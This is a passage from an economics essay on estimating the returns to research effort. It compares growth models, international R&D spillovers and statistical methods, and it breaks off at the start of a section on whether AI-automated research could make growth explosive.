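| Ang and Madsen | Six Asian economies, 1953–2006 | The same, plus regressions of new patents | Second-wave |
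| Saunoris | United States, 1960–2007 | Cointegration tests | Second-wave |
| Luintel and Khan | 19 OECD countries, 1981–2000 | Regressions of new patents | Hybrid |
| Herzer | United States and, separately, 19 other OECD countries, 1980–2014 | Unit-root and cointegration tests | Semi-endogenous |

Herzer reviewed 17 earlier studies. Nine favoured second-wave models, three favoured the hybrid and one favoured the semi-endogenous model. Three had results that fit none of these, and one found evidence against semi-endogenous growth without supporting the alternative. Many of the studies have the same weaknesses, so we should not treat the nine-to-one count as a vote.

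### Why the tests disagree

Whether research intensity has risen depends on how economists measure it. R&D as a share of US GDP looks flat from 1957, but Ha and Howitt acknowledge that it would have a substantial upward trend without defence and space research, which grew fastest in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In their own data, researchers as a share of US workers show a significant upward trend, which implies that the share roughly doubled between 1950 and 2000. A unit-root test nevertheless indicated that this share returns to a fixed average. Herzer explains that such tests can wrongly produce this result when they allow too few past years to influence the present one. He finds a very strong upward trend in the share of workers doing research between 1980 and 2014, while TFP growth did not rise persistently.

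The broader and longer series that Bloom and colleagues use creates a bigger problem for second-wave models. US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and 2000–2014, while the population grew by a factor of about 2.4, or 1.2 per cent a year. If the number of products is proportional to the population, research effort per product rose nearly tenfold. Yet TFP growth fell by almost half. With β = 0, it should have risen nearly tenfold if λ is 1, and by more than half even if λ is only 0.2.

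On the same figures, allowing for product growth lowers the estimate of β. If the number of products grew by 1.2 per cent a year, research productivity per product fell by 3.9 per cent a year instead of 5.1. Dividing by TFP growth of 1.65 per cent gives a β of about 2.4 and an r of about 0.42, compared with 3.1 and 0.32 when we ignore product growth. The number of products would have had to grow 41-fold for research productivity per product not to have fallen.

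This calculation, like nearly all the tests, uses a stand-in for the number of products. Employment and GDP are convenient, but they may grow faster or more slowly than the number of products. GDP has another weakness, because if firms and governments budget a fixed share of their income for research, R&D will move with GDP whether or not the number of products is growing. Laincz and Peretto (2006) use a rough count for the US, treating each business establishment as a product. They report that research staff per establishment was stable between 1964 and 2001, although Herzer notes that one of their own tests could not rule out a lasting drift.

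Short samples are a problem because semi-endogenous economies can take decades to approach their long-run path. Close to that path, the gap between actual and long-run growth shrinks each year by a fraction roughly equal to β times the growth rate of technology. With technology growing at 1.4 per cent, half the gap closes in about 16 years if β is 3.1 and about 50 years if β is 1.

The equation gives the TFP growth that Ha and Howitt should have observed if the semi-endogenous model were true. In their linear trend, the growth of research effort falls from about 8 per cent a year in 1950 to a little over 1 per cent in 2000. If r is 0.3, β is 3.1 and TFP growth starts at 1.4 per cent, TFP growth rises to about 1.8 per cent in the late 1960s and falls to about 1.1 per cent by 2000. With a β of 1, it stays between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent throughout. Actual growth did not follow the predicted path,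 since it slowed between 1964 and 1975 and then recovered. But an oil shock or a computer boom could easily hide movements this small. Ha and Howitt accept that half a century may be too short for the long-run relationships to appear, though they reply that a theory with such long lags would have little relevance to policy. Their data also end during a productivity boom, and US TFP growth has since slowed, as the semi-endogenous model predicts.

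Poor data make it harder to find any link between research and technology. For the period Ang and Madsen studied, South Korea has no R&D data before 1968, Singapore and Taiwan have none before 1971, and China has only one year of data before 1978. Herzer argues that filling such gaps with estimates biases the tests against the semi-endogenous model, because large errors can hide a real link between research and TFP. In principle, the errors should also hide a link between research and the number of products, so they cannot fully explain why the tests found one link and not the other.

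Several studies measure technology by patents, which may not track productivity. Herzer calculates that the US patent stock grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2014. If technology had grown that fast, output per worker should have grown by more than 4 per cent a year, but it grew by 1.6 per cent. Ang and Madsen's tests on 26 countries between 1870 and 2010 imply that the patent stock had no lasting upward movement and so could not have driven growth.

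The patent regressions that support second-wave models also imply that policy can raise long-run growth only slightly, which weakens one of the models' main attractions. Ang and Madsen's estimates of λ from patents are below 0.1, so doubling research intensity would raise growth from 2 per cent a year to less than 2.15 per cent. A λ this low also makes the second-wave model hard to reject, because even large changes in research intensity would barely affect growth.

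Herzer's tests avoid several of these problems, but they cover only 35 years, during which the share of workers in research rose strongly. A second-wave model would fit any such period poorly. His result is good evidence that research per worker can rise for decades without raising growth, but weaker evidence about β because of the slow adjustment just described.

### If new products replace exhausted ones

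Early second-wave models assume that a constant number of researchers can keep improving the same product at a constant rate. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept that the case studies of Bloom and colleagues contradict this assumption. In their model, each product becomes harder to improve, but new products replace the exhausted ones. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras. When there was little left to improve, digital cameras replaced them, and engineers could work on improving sensors and software.

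New firms in the model do research to invent products, and existing firms develop the products they already sell. At a random moment, a firm runs out of ideas for improving its product. The average quality of other products keeps rising, and the firm closes once its product falls too far behind. A study that followed any one product would find research productivity falling, but the economy keeps growing at a constant rate because there are always new products with room for improvement.

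Aghion and colleagues choose parameter values that match US data on business establishments and growth of 2 per cent a year. About 1.67 percentage points of that growth come from better products and 0.33 from greater variety. If population growth fell from 1 per cent to zero, the 2 per cent rate would fall only to 1.78 per cent in their model, whereas in a semi-endogenous model it would eventually fall to zero.

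This reply is coherent, so a fall in research productivity for chips or corn cannot settle the argument by itself. Neither can the firm-level results, because they include only firms that survived long enough to be measured, and in this model new firms make the breakthroughs.

But the model depends on two strong assumptions. A new product starts at a fixed fraction of the current average quality (87 per cent in the calibration), however advanced the economy has become, and inventing it always takes the same amount of labour. Together these assumptions imply that breakthroughs never get harder, which is the point in dispute. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started from a fixed level of quality instead, their model would become semi-endogenous. They support the assumptions with evidence that newer US factories are more productive than earlier ones were and that the cost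 of starting a business rises with productivity. But most new establishments are not breakthroughs, and the cost of opening a restaurant is weak evidence of how much research it takes to invent a successor to the digital camera.

The model also requires research effort per product to stay constant, so it does not explain why US research effort has grown so much faster than the population since the 1930s.

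### Would fewer products make us richer?

Philip Trammell raised a different kind of objection in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025), which he summarises in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If researchers are spread too thinly over many products, an economy could grow faster by making fewer products.

Suppose the population is constant, products improve by 2 per cent a year and λ is 1. If the government halves the number of products and moves the researchers to those that remain, research per product doubles and growth rises to 4 per cent. People lose some variety, but they can consume more of the remaining products. With the degree of substitution between products that Aghion and colleagues assume, the net loss is equivalent to a 21 per cent cut in consumption. Faster growth makes up for it in about 12 years, and after 50 years people are more than twice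 as well off as they would have been. If λ is 0.5, making up the loss takes about 28 years.

The government could then halve the number of products again, and the gains from each halving would outweigh the losses sooner than the last time. Trammell shows that almost all second-wave models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. This result requires that the range can shrink towards zero and that researchers can switch products instantly. Even without those extreme assumptions, the gains are enormous. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), permanently returning to the product variety of the early modern period would, under standard assumptions, be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of consumption.

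One possible answer is that economies really have been this inefficient, because each inventor needs a new product to earn a profit and so repeats work others have already done. Trammell finds this implausible, since any country, or even a single firm or charity, could have captured some of the gains by concentrating its research.

A better answer is that adding researchers to the same product achieves very little. Perhaps no team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Young's original model avoids the problem in this way. After Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem, Aghion and colleagues added an upper limit on how fast a product can improve. If λ were 0.1 in the example above, making up for the lost variety would take about 160 years.

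However, this answer removes much of the reason for a second-wave model. If extra researchers achieve almost nothing on an existing product, a growing population would barely speed up growth even with a fixed number of products. The spread of research over more products would then not explain why growth has not accelerated. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* makes this argument and adds that such severe diminishing returns are empirically questionable.

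A commenter on Trammell's summary asked whether different assumptions about what people want could fix the models, for instance if people quickly tire of having more of the same product. Trammell thinks this could work, but only with assumptions chosen to keep growth steady. His best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most of the long fall in research productivity. He still gives second-wave models some weight because many growth theorists accept them, but he notes that theorists may write about them more often partly because they are harder to get to work.

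## Whose researchers produce a country's growth?

American firms use ideas from all over the world, so part of US productivity growth comes from research in other countries. Yet Bloom and colleagues, like many other researchers, divide US productivity growth by US research effort alone.

If foreign ideas also raise US technology, research effort in the idea production function should include the foreign researchers who produce them. Because r is technology growth divided by research growth, including them changes r only if their number grows at a different rate from the number of US researchers. The table shows how much r could change if technology grows at 1.3 per cent a year.

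| Growth of the research pool, per cent a year | r | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

Sharing ideas also limits what one country can achieve alone. *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation* (Bottazzi and Peri, 2005) uses data on 15 rich countries, of whose research staff the United States employed 43 per cent. If these countries share all their ideas and r is 0.33, doubling research in all 15 would eventually make technology about a quarter more advanced. Doubling it only in the United States would make technology about an eighth more advanced.

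### Foreign research and domestic productivity

Economists call the benefit that one country gets from another's research an international spillover. Coe and Helpman (1995), in *International R&D Spillovers*, estimated it for 22 countries between 1971 and 1990. They measured each country's research by its R&D stock, which is the accumulated R&D spending of its businesses. They also gave each country a foreign R&D stock, the average of its trading partners' stocks weighted by how much it imports from each. They then estimated

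log TFP = country constant + a × log(domestic R&D stock) + b × log(foreign R&D stock)

In the simplest version, a is 0.097 and b is 0.092, so a 10 per cent larger foreign stock goes with about 0.9 per cent higher productivity. When Coe and Helpman allowed the seven largest economies (the G7) to differ, a rose to 0.22 for those countries and b fell to 0.06. In their 1993 working paper of the same name, they estimated that trading partners receive about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of G7 research.

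Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, repeated the exercise with newer methods, 24 countries and data up to 2004. The domestic elasticity hardly changed, at 0.095, but the foreign one more than doubled to 0.213.

These elasticities can be converted to r because, if R&D stocks grow at the same rate everywhere, TFP grows at (a + b) times that rate. The updated estimates therefore give an r of about 0.31 for all the countries together, compared with 0.10 for one country that expands its research alone. The 0.31 is close to the 0.32 from US aggregate data, but this is partly a coincidence, because Coe and colleagues measure R&D in constant dollars without adjusting for researchers' rising pay. An r based on researchers would be higher.

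The estimate of the foreign elasticity is also fragile. When Coe and colleagues add average years of schooling to the equation, it falls from 0.21 to about 0.12. When they estimate the equation separately for each country, the average elasticity is only about 0.02, although each country then has just 34 annual observations. They also report that Chihwa Kao and co-authors applied newer methods to the original data in 1999 and found that the foreign elasticity was not statistically significant.

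### Do spillovers follow trade?

Coe and Helpman's import weights reflect the theory that countries learn from the goods they import. Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, tested this by replacing each country's real import shares with random ones. If trade carried the spillovers, the random shares should have produced a weaker result. Over 1,000 random draws, the foreign elasticity averaged 0.157, higher than the 0.092 from real trade, and the equation explained more of the variation in productivity. The United States supplied 76 per cent of Canada's imports in 1990. In one draw, Canada imported more from Portugal than from the United States, yet this draw matched the result from real trade in one of his tests.

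Coe and Hoffmaister (1999) pointed out in their reply, *Are There International R&D Spillovers Among Randomly Matched Trade Partners?*, that Keller's weights are essentially simple averages with some random error. Keller drew a number for each of 21 partners from the same range and scaled the numbers to add up to one, so a typical partner got a share of about 5 per cent and hardly any got more than 10. With weights that varied more, Coe and Hoffmaister found extremely small spillovers and a worse fit.

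The reply supports the claim that foreign research matters, but not the claim that trade carries it, because a simple average of foreign research works about as well as one weighted by import shares. In the 2008 update, the import-weighted measure does better when both are in the same equation, but Coe and colleagues attribute this mainly to how closely the two move together. For estimating r, the size of the pool matters more than the channel, and Keller's result gives some support for treating the rich countries as a single pool.

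A more serious problem is that foreign R&D stocks rise smoothly for almost every country. TFP has also risen, so the estimated effect of foreign research could include any worldwide improvement in TFP, whatever its cause. The estimate changes a lot when schooling is added to the equation, which suggests that this happens to some extent.

### Evidence from patents

Patents give more direct evidence of where ideas come from and where people use them. Inventors have to pay for a patent in each country where they want protection, so they usually patent abroad only where the invention is likely to be worth something. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) modeled this decision and fitted the model to data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies. They found that foreign research is about two-thirds as potent as domestic research, and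 that the United States and Japan together drive at least two-thirds of growth in each of the five.

If we apply the two-thirds figure to the five largest research workforces in Bottazzi and Peri's data, domestic staff do about 60 per cent of the effective research behind US growth and about 11 per cent of that behind French growth. The main weakness is that the two-thirds figure depends on the model. Firms may also patent abroad to block a competitor, in which case a foreign patent does not show that anyone there will use the idea.

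Bottazzi and Peri instead estimate how a country's stock of patents depends on its own research and on foreign patents. They use 15 countries between 1973 and 1999, and count applications at the US patent office by the country where the inventor lives. They give more weight to patents that later patents cite often. Their long-run equation is

log(domestic patent stock) = r_d × log(research staff) + s × log(foreign patent stock)

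Here r_d is λ/β, the returns to a country's own research when foreign knowledge stays fixed, and s measures the spillover. If every country expands research at the same rate, each also benefits from the others' new patents, which in turn benefit from its own. With patent stocks growing at the same rate everywhere, the equation gives

r for all countries together = r_d / (1 − s)

The last column of the table applies this formula to their estimates.

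| What the equation controls for | r_d | s | r for all countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus a trend for each country | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| The same, with simple patent counts | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Fixed differences, plus an effect for each year | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.0 |

The spillover is positive in every row, and *R&D, Innovation and Knowledge Spillovers* (Castagnetti, 2013) found a larger one after allowing for shocks that affect several countries at once. But r varies almost fivefold with the choice of controls. These values are also for patents rather than TFP. If a 1 per cent increase in patents raises TFP by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, r for TFP is between 0.04 and 0.35.

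US inventors file many minor inventions at their home patent office, while foreigners tend to file only their more valuable ones. Controlling for fixed differences between countries corrects for this if the gap is constant. But if foreign firms became more inclined to file in the United States as their exports grew, their research would look more productive than it was. A separate trend for each country would remove a steady change of this kind, but also much of the long-run growth in research that we want to study.

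### Why comparing countries can give a different answer

World data show how technology responds when total research grows, while panel data, which follow several countries over time, can show how a country fares when its research grows faster than other countries'.

Suppose world research grows at 4 per cent a year, technology grows at 1.3 per cent, and every country can use every new idea at once. If one country expands its research by 6 per cent a year and another by 2 per cent, technology still grows at the same rate in both. Comparing the two countries would therefore suggest that research has no effect on productivity, while data for the whole world would give an r of 0.33. Both calculations are correct, but we can use only the world estimate to predict what would happen if everyone did more research.

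Comparing patents can produce the opposite error. If researchers in both countries are equally inventive, patents in the country with faster-growing research will eventually grow 4 percentage points faster each year. The comparison then gives an r_d of 1, even if patents per researcher are falling everywhere because ideas are getting harder to find.

The controls in a panel determine which of these comparisons the economist makes. Year effects remove anything that affects all countries equally in a given year, including growth in the knowledge they share. This probably helps explain why Bottazzi and Peri's r_d is as high as 0.75 when year effects are included.

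Year effects also leave little evidence about spillovers. For a small country such as Ireland or Norway, the foreign patent stock is nearly the whole world stock, so it grows at almost the same rate as any other small country's. Year effects remove this shared growth, so the estimate of s depends largely on the United States and Japan, which own enough of the world's patents that their foreign stocks grow at different rates.

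Country trends also remove steady growth in both research and patents, so the estimate depends on whether patents grow unusually fast when research does. Long delays between research and its results could obscure that link and help explain why r_d falls to 0.30. A good panel estimate may be the right guide for a government deciding how much research to fund, but to estimate r for the whole technological frontier, we have to add the spillovers back or use data on the whole pool.

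### Which researchers belong in the pool?

The next table compares the growth of several possible pools of researchers. The last column uses technology growth of 1.3 per cent a year for every pool, to isolate the effect of the choice of pool.

| Pool | Measure and source | Period | Growth, per cent a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | R&D spending divided by graduate pay, Bloom and colleagues | 1930s to 2000–2014 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
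| United States | Number of researchers, Growiec and colleagues | 1968–2019 | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| Advanced countries | Number of researchers, Fernald and Jones | 1950–2007 | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| United States | R&D stock, Coe and colleagues | 1971–2004 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| US trading partners | R&D stock weighted by imports, Coe and colleagues | 1971–2004 | 5.6 | 0.23 |

Over the long run, it hardly matters whether we count only US researchers or those of all advanced countries, because both groups grew at a little over 4 per cent a year. The choice matters more after 1970, when research grew much faster abroad. If domestic research makes up 60 per cent of the effective pool, as in the calculation from Eaton and Kortum's result, then the pool in Coe and colleagues' data grew at about 4 per cent a year and r is about 0.32.

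In his 2002 paper, Jones counted researchers in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain, which employed 87 per cent of the research staff in Bottazzi and Peri's sample. Even if the number of researchers grew 5 percentage points faster each year in the other ten countries than in these five, including them would initially raise the growth rate of the total by only about 0.7 percentage points.

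China could make a much larger difference. Bottazzi and Peri put their 15 countries' share of world R&D at about 90 per cent, so before 2000 economists could leave out the rest of the world without changing the total much. Research in China has expanded rapidly since then. It grew by more than 20 per cent a year at the listed firms that Boeing and Hünermund studied, though those firms are not representative of the whole country.

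Suppose research grows at 2 per cent a year in the countries that initially do 90 per cent of it and at 10 per cent a year elsewhere. After 20 years, the faster-growing countries do 35 per cent of the world's research, and total research has grown at an average of 3.7 per cent a year. With technology growth of 1.3 per cent a year, r would be 0.65 if we counted only the slower-growing countries, but 0.35 if we counted all countries.

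### Research that catches up with the frontier

Counting all researchers equally is probably wrong, because some research mainly helps a country adopt technology that already exists elsewhere. Between 1971 and 2004, South Korea's R&D stock rose more than 4,600-fold from a tiny base, while its TFP rose 3.4-fold. That research may have been very valuable to Korea, but much of the early work probably added little to the technology available in the United States. Including it in full overstates the growth of the research pool and understates r.

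Bottazzi and Peri's results fit this view. In the eight countries outside the G7, a 10 per cent increase in knowledge from the G7 goes with about 7.5 per cent more domestic patents in the long run, while a country's own research has no clear effect. The estimated effect of knowledge from outside the G7 on G7 patents is negative, which Bottazzi and Peri find puzzling, so we should not put much weight on the exact figures. Patents filed in the United States are also a poor measure of research that adapts foreign technology to local needs.

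Excluding all research in poorer countries would also be a mistake, since their firms may reach the frontier and start producing ideas that others use. One solution is to weight researchers by their contribution to new technology. Spain and Sweden had similar numbers of research staff in Bottazzi and Peri's data, but inventors in Sweden filed about seven times as many US patent applications, so a patent count gives Sweden far more weight than a headcount does. However, the patent count is biased towards countries that sell a lot to the United States.

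### Barriers and delays

A foreign idea raises productivity only where firms can use it. Coe and colleagues find that countries benefit more from both domestic and foreign R&D when doing business is easier, higher education is better and patent protection is stronger. But countries with good universities also differ in many other ways, so these cross-country comparisons do not show how much any single reform would achieve.

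If barriers have fallen, the effective pool has grown faster than the number of researchers. US imports rose from 5.5 to 15.3 per cent of GDP between 1971 and 2004, and foreign ideas may have become easier to use as well. Suppose foreign research was one-third as useful to the United States as domestic research at the start of a 40-year period and two-thirds as useful at the end. With the workforces of the five large countries above, the effective pool would grow nearly 0.6 percentage points a year faster as a result. If the number of researchers grew at 4 per cent a year, r would be about 0.28 instead of 0.33.

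Ideas also take time to spread. Bottazzi and Peri simulate an unexpected increase in US research staff and find that it has its largest effect on patenting, in the US and abroad, after five to ten years. In the simulation, the initial increase leads to further hiring, and US research staff eventually settle about 28 per cent above their original path. After 23 years, the patent stock is about 8 per cent higher in the US and about 2 per cent higher in a typical foreign country.

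A constant delay before ideas reach firms does not affect the estimate of r if research grows at a steady rate, because research grew as fast ten years ago as it does now. The delay biases the estimate when research growth changes. For example, if research in China starts growing faster and its ideas take a decade to reach American firms, dividing current US productivity growth by current growth in world research will make r look too low.

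## How precisely can the returns be estimated?

Most estimates of r so far come from average growth rates over several decades, and few include a margin of error. Such smooth trends are enough to estimate r fairly well if research drives technology as the equation assumes. They provide much less information about λ and β separately, and they cannot show that research caused the growth.

### Why trends reveal only the ratio

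Suppose research effort grows at 4 per cent a year and technology at 1.3 per cent. Then β must be about 3.1 if λ is 1, about 1.5 if λ is 0.5, and about 0.3 if λ is 0.1. Every pair implies technology growth of 1.3 per cent in every year, so we could not tell which pair is right from any amount of data on this path, but r is about 0.32 for all of them.

US data come close to this case. With λ = 1, Bloom and colleagues get a β of 3.1. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technological progress, their estimate falls to 2.4 when λ is 0.75. The value of r falls only from 0.32 to 0.31.

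The small shift occurs because TFP growth slowed. In the earlier formula for these data, β = (4.3λ + 0.8) / 1.65, the 0.8 represents that slowdown. Lowering λ doesn't change the 0.8, so β falls by a smaller percentage than λ and r drops slightly. If TFP growth had been constant, r would have been 0.38 for any λ.

### Four methods

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways of estimating the idea production function. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. For US TFP between 1948 and 2014, this gives 1.41/5.15, or about 0.27. The method is exact on a balanced growth path and works well when research effort rises steadily and λ is large. Otherwise, it can be far off. For a chess program, it gave an estimate of r nearly three times as high as a fuller model did.

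A regression can estimate λ and β separately. It fits

log(growth rate of A) = constant + λ × log R − β × log A

to many short intervals. Technology has to rise in every interval, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, but US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983. Longer intervals would avoid the falls, but the regression also assumes that research effort changes little within each interval. Erdil and colleagues therefore do not use it for TFP.

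Maximum likelihood estimation adds random shocks to the idea production function and finds the values of λ, β and the other parameters that make the observed history most probable. A year of falling TFP is no longer a problem, because a bad shock can explain it. However, the economist has to assume how the shocks behave. In the version Erdil and colleagues use for US TFP, anything that doubles expected growth also doubles the variance of growth. They warn that seemingly small changes to this assumption can alter the estimates substantially.

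Bayesian estimation uses the same kind of model but starts with a probability distribution for each parameter, called a prior, and updates it with the data. It can produce an estimate from a single observation, though that estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Erdil and colleagues use it for areas of software where they have little data. Their priors are deliberately vague and imply a 90 per cent chance that r is between about 0.03 and 37.5.

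### The estimate for US productivity

Erdil and colleagues apply maximum likelihood to the TFP and research data that Bloom and colleagues compiled. To measure the uncertainty, they refit the model to 100 resampled versions of the data.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r | 0.245 | too large to be useful |
| r, assuming λ is above 0 | 0.251 | 0.056 |

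The estimates of β and λ are so imprecise that β could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 10. The standard error of r is enormous because r is a ratio whose denominator may be close to zero, so it can take almost any value. Six of the 100 resampled versions gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. If we rule out negative values of λ, an approximate 95 per cent interval for r runs from 0.14 to 0.36, which includes the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues.

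The narrow interval depends on assuming that research has an effect. If it had none, data favouring an effect at least this strongly would still occur about 13 per cent of the time, so the usual tests cannot reject λ = 0. One reason is that US TFP has stayed fairly close to a straight line, which the equation can also produce with λ = 0 and β = 1.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growing research effort drove US productivity must have other reasons to believe it. This is fair, because the data are too weak to distinguish a large effect from none. But it doesn't mean that research is useless, since the best estimate of λ is well above zero.

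### Why 66 years of data contain so little information

The data cover 66 year-to-year changes, but TFP and research effort rose together for most of that time, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.974. We can separate λ from β only by using periods when the two series moved differently. The sample is equivalent to only about three independent observations for this purpose, by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb.

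The ratio r doesn't have this problem, but it is still uncertain because growth fluctuates. Suppose random shocks typically move annual TFP growth by 1.5 percentage points. Average growth over 66 years could then easily be 0.36 points too high or too low, so r could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.34. Quarterly data wouldn't help much, because the precision of an average growth rate depends mainly on how many years it covers.

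Long delays between research and its effect on productivity make the estimates even less precise. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, find that US government research clearly raises productivity only after 8 to 15 years. A sample of 66 years contains just four separate 15-year periods. The delay probably also varies between projects, which spreads the effect of any change in research over many years and makes it harder to detect.

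Research effort can also respond to productivity. When firms hire more researchers in promising fields, research looks more effective than it is, as in the patent regressions. Government spending can create the opposite error. The oil shocks of the 1970s led the United States to spend more on energy research while productivity was growing slowly, which makes research look less effective than it was.

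Finally, other things that raise productivity may have grown alongside research. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's growth accounts, public infrastructure, such as roads and power systems, contributed 0.33 of the 1.98 percentage points of annual TFP growth between 1947 and 1969, and 0.09 of the 0.87 points between 2010 and 2021. Over the whole period, infrastructure accounts for about a sixth of TFP growth. Removing that sixth would lower r from 0.32 to about 0.27. The size of the correction is uncertain because Fieldhouse and Mertens take the effect of infrastructure from earlier studies.

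### Evidence from government funding decisions

A better test would use changes in research that were unrelated to the state of the economy or technology. Fieldhouse and Mertens look for such changes in the research budgets that the US Congress approved between 1947 and 2019 for five federal agencies, which cover defence, energy, space, health and basic science.

They found 257 large changes, meaning increases of at least 5 per cent or cuts of at least 2.5 per cent after inflation. They then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made each one. They set aside 46 that responded to short-run economic conditions, such as the extra money for health research in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others concerned a specific mission, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

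For each change, Fieldhouse and Mertens measure whether TFP over the next 15 years differed from a prediction based on earlier data. The prediction uses past productivity, existing research and share prices in innovative industries. Share prices matter because investors may notice a promising technology long before it raises productivity.

TFP changes little for several years after an increase in nondefence research, then rises. For every 1 per cent increase in the government's R&D capital, which is its accumulated research spending minus depreciation, TFP is about 0.2 per cent higher after 15 years. Part of this gain comes from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the meantime. Without that part, the elasticity is 0.11, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.15. For defence research, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect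 is positive.

The nondefence result holds up in most checks. The elasticity is 0.10 using all 257 changes and the smaller ones that Fieldhouse and Mertens did not classify, so the judgements about motive hardly affect it. Leaving out the space agency NASA still gives 0.11, though the interval widens to 0.08–0.20. The result depends more on the years around 1960, when the space race began, and is only marginally significant without them. It also depends on the assumed depreciation rate of research. The elasticity is 0.18 with no depreciation and 0.09 with twice the official rate.

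This independent evidence, which the US trends could not provide, supports a λ above zero, at least for civilian government research. In principle, similar studies could also measure λ. For example, λ = 1 with β = 3.1 fits the US trends about as well as λ = 0.2 with β = 1. A permanent 1 per cent increase in all research would raise technology by about 0.17 per cent after 15 years with the first pair, but by only 0.04 per cent with the second. We cannot compare these numbers directly with Fieldhouse and Mertens's 0.2 per cent, because Congress changed only one part of US research and later reversed some of the changes.

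### High returns with a low r

Government R&D capital averages about 6 per cent of GDP. Increasing it by 1 per cent therefore costs 0.06 per cent of GDP and raises output by about 0.11 per cent, so each extra dollar adds about $1.85 to output every year. Fieldhouse and Mertens get annual returns of 140 to 210 per cent across their reliable estimates, before subtracting depreciation of about 16 per cent. The first version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a wider range of 150 to 300 per cent.

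Such returns are consistent with an r of only 0.32, because a rate of return compares the output gained with the money spent, whereas r compares two percentage changes. With an elasticity of 0.11, doubling government R&D capital would raise productivity by only about 8 per cent, but this would be an excellent investment for an initial cost of 6 per cent of GDP. The return is high because research is a small part of the economy and its results are useful throughout it.

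The return would also fall as research expanded. If government R&D capital rose from 6 to 12 per cent of GDP and the elasticity stayed the same, an extra dollar would add only about 90 cents a year.

We can roughly convert these returns into a value of r for US research as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens combine their result with an estimate by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers that all US research returns 67 per cent a year. Together, the two estimates imply that private research returns 56 per cent, assuming defence research returns nothing. Business R&D capital averages 6.3 per cent of GDP and nondefence government R&D capital 3.9 per cent. Expanding both by 1 per cent would then raise productivity by about 0.10 per cent.

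This estimate matches the 0.10 that studies of international trade found for one country expanding its research alone. It is lower than 0.32 partly because it leaves out the ideas the United States would gain if other countries did more research too. Fieldhouse and Mertens's data also stop after 15 years, and some of the benefits may arrive later.

### How much each choice matters

The interval of 0.14–0.36 assumes that economists have chosen the right data and model. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these choices at a time. The starting value of r varies because some comparisons cover only part of the period.

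| Choice | Change | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | λ is 0.2 instead of 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Method, 1948–2014 | Maximum likelihood instead of dividing growth rates | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Period | Since the 1980s instead of since the 1930s | 0.32 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Researcher pool, 1971–2004 | Add research by US trading partners | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Talent | The average researcher is half as able as in the 1930s, and pay does not reflect it | 0.32 | 0.40 |
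| Research equipment, since 1968 | Count equipment as well as researchers | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Number of products | Measure research effort per product | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Output | Add a large unrecorded gain from the internet | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Output | Remove gains from better matching of people to jobs | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Output | Remove gains from public infrastructure | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Output, since 1968 | Count patents instead of TFP | 0.62 | 1.9 |

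Using patents changes the estimate of r by far the most, but r for patents is not directly comparable with r for productivity. Among the TFP-based estimates, the choice of period and researcher pool affects r more than the statistical method does.

The estimate of r for the period since the 1980s is rough. Research productivity fell by about 2.4 per cent a year, which Bloom and colleagues attribute entirely to rising research effort. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, TFP grew by 1.0 to 1.15 per cent a year for most of those years. Dividing these growth rates by 2.4 gives an r between 0.4 and 0.5, but two decades is a short period, and it includes the computer boom of the late 1990s.

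Changes in the same direction can add up. If researchers' average ability also fell by 1 per cent a year after the 1980s, r for that period would be between 0.7 and 0.8. If we start from the long-run estimate of 0.32 and remove the gains from job matching and infrastructure, r falls to about 0.2. For productivity, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore more realistic than the statistical interval, and values around 0.3 have the most support.

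## When would automated research make growth explosive?

As long as people do the research, research effort cannot outgrow the population forever, and with an r of about 0.3, technology grows even more slowly than effort. AI systems that could do research would remove the population limit. Their number depends on software, chips and money, and better technology can increase all three. Whether this feedback makes growth explosive depends on r and on which jobs still need people.

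### A general test

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Type II is the hyperbolic case, which economists also call a singularity.

Most of the cases below reduce to an equation of the form

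growth rate of X = c × X^m

where X is technology or capital and c is a constant. If m is negative, growth slows as X rises. If m is zero, growth is steady. If m is positive, every increase in X speeds up the next one, and X becomes infinite after

1 / (m × initial growth rate)

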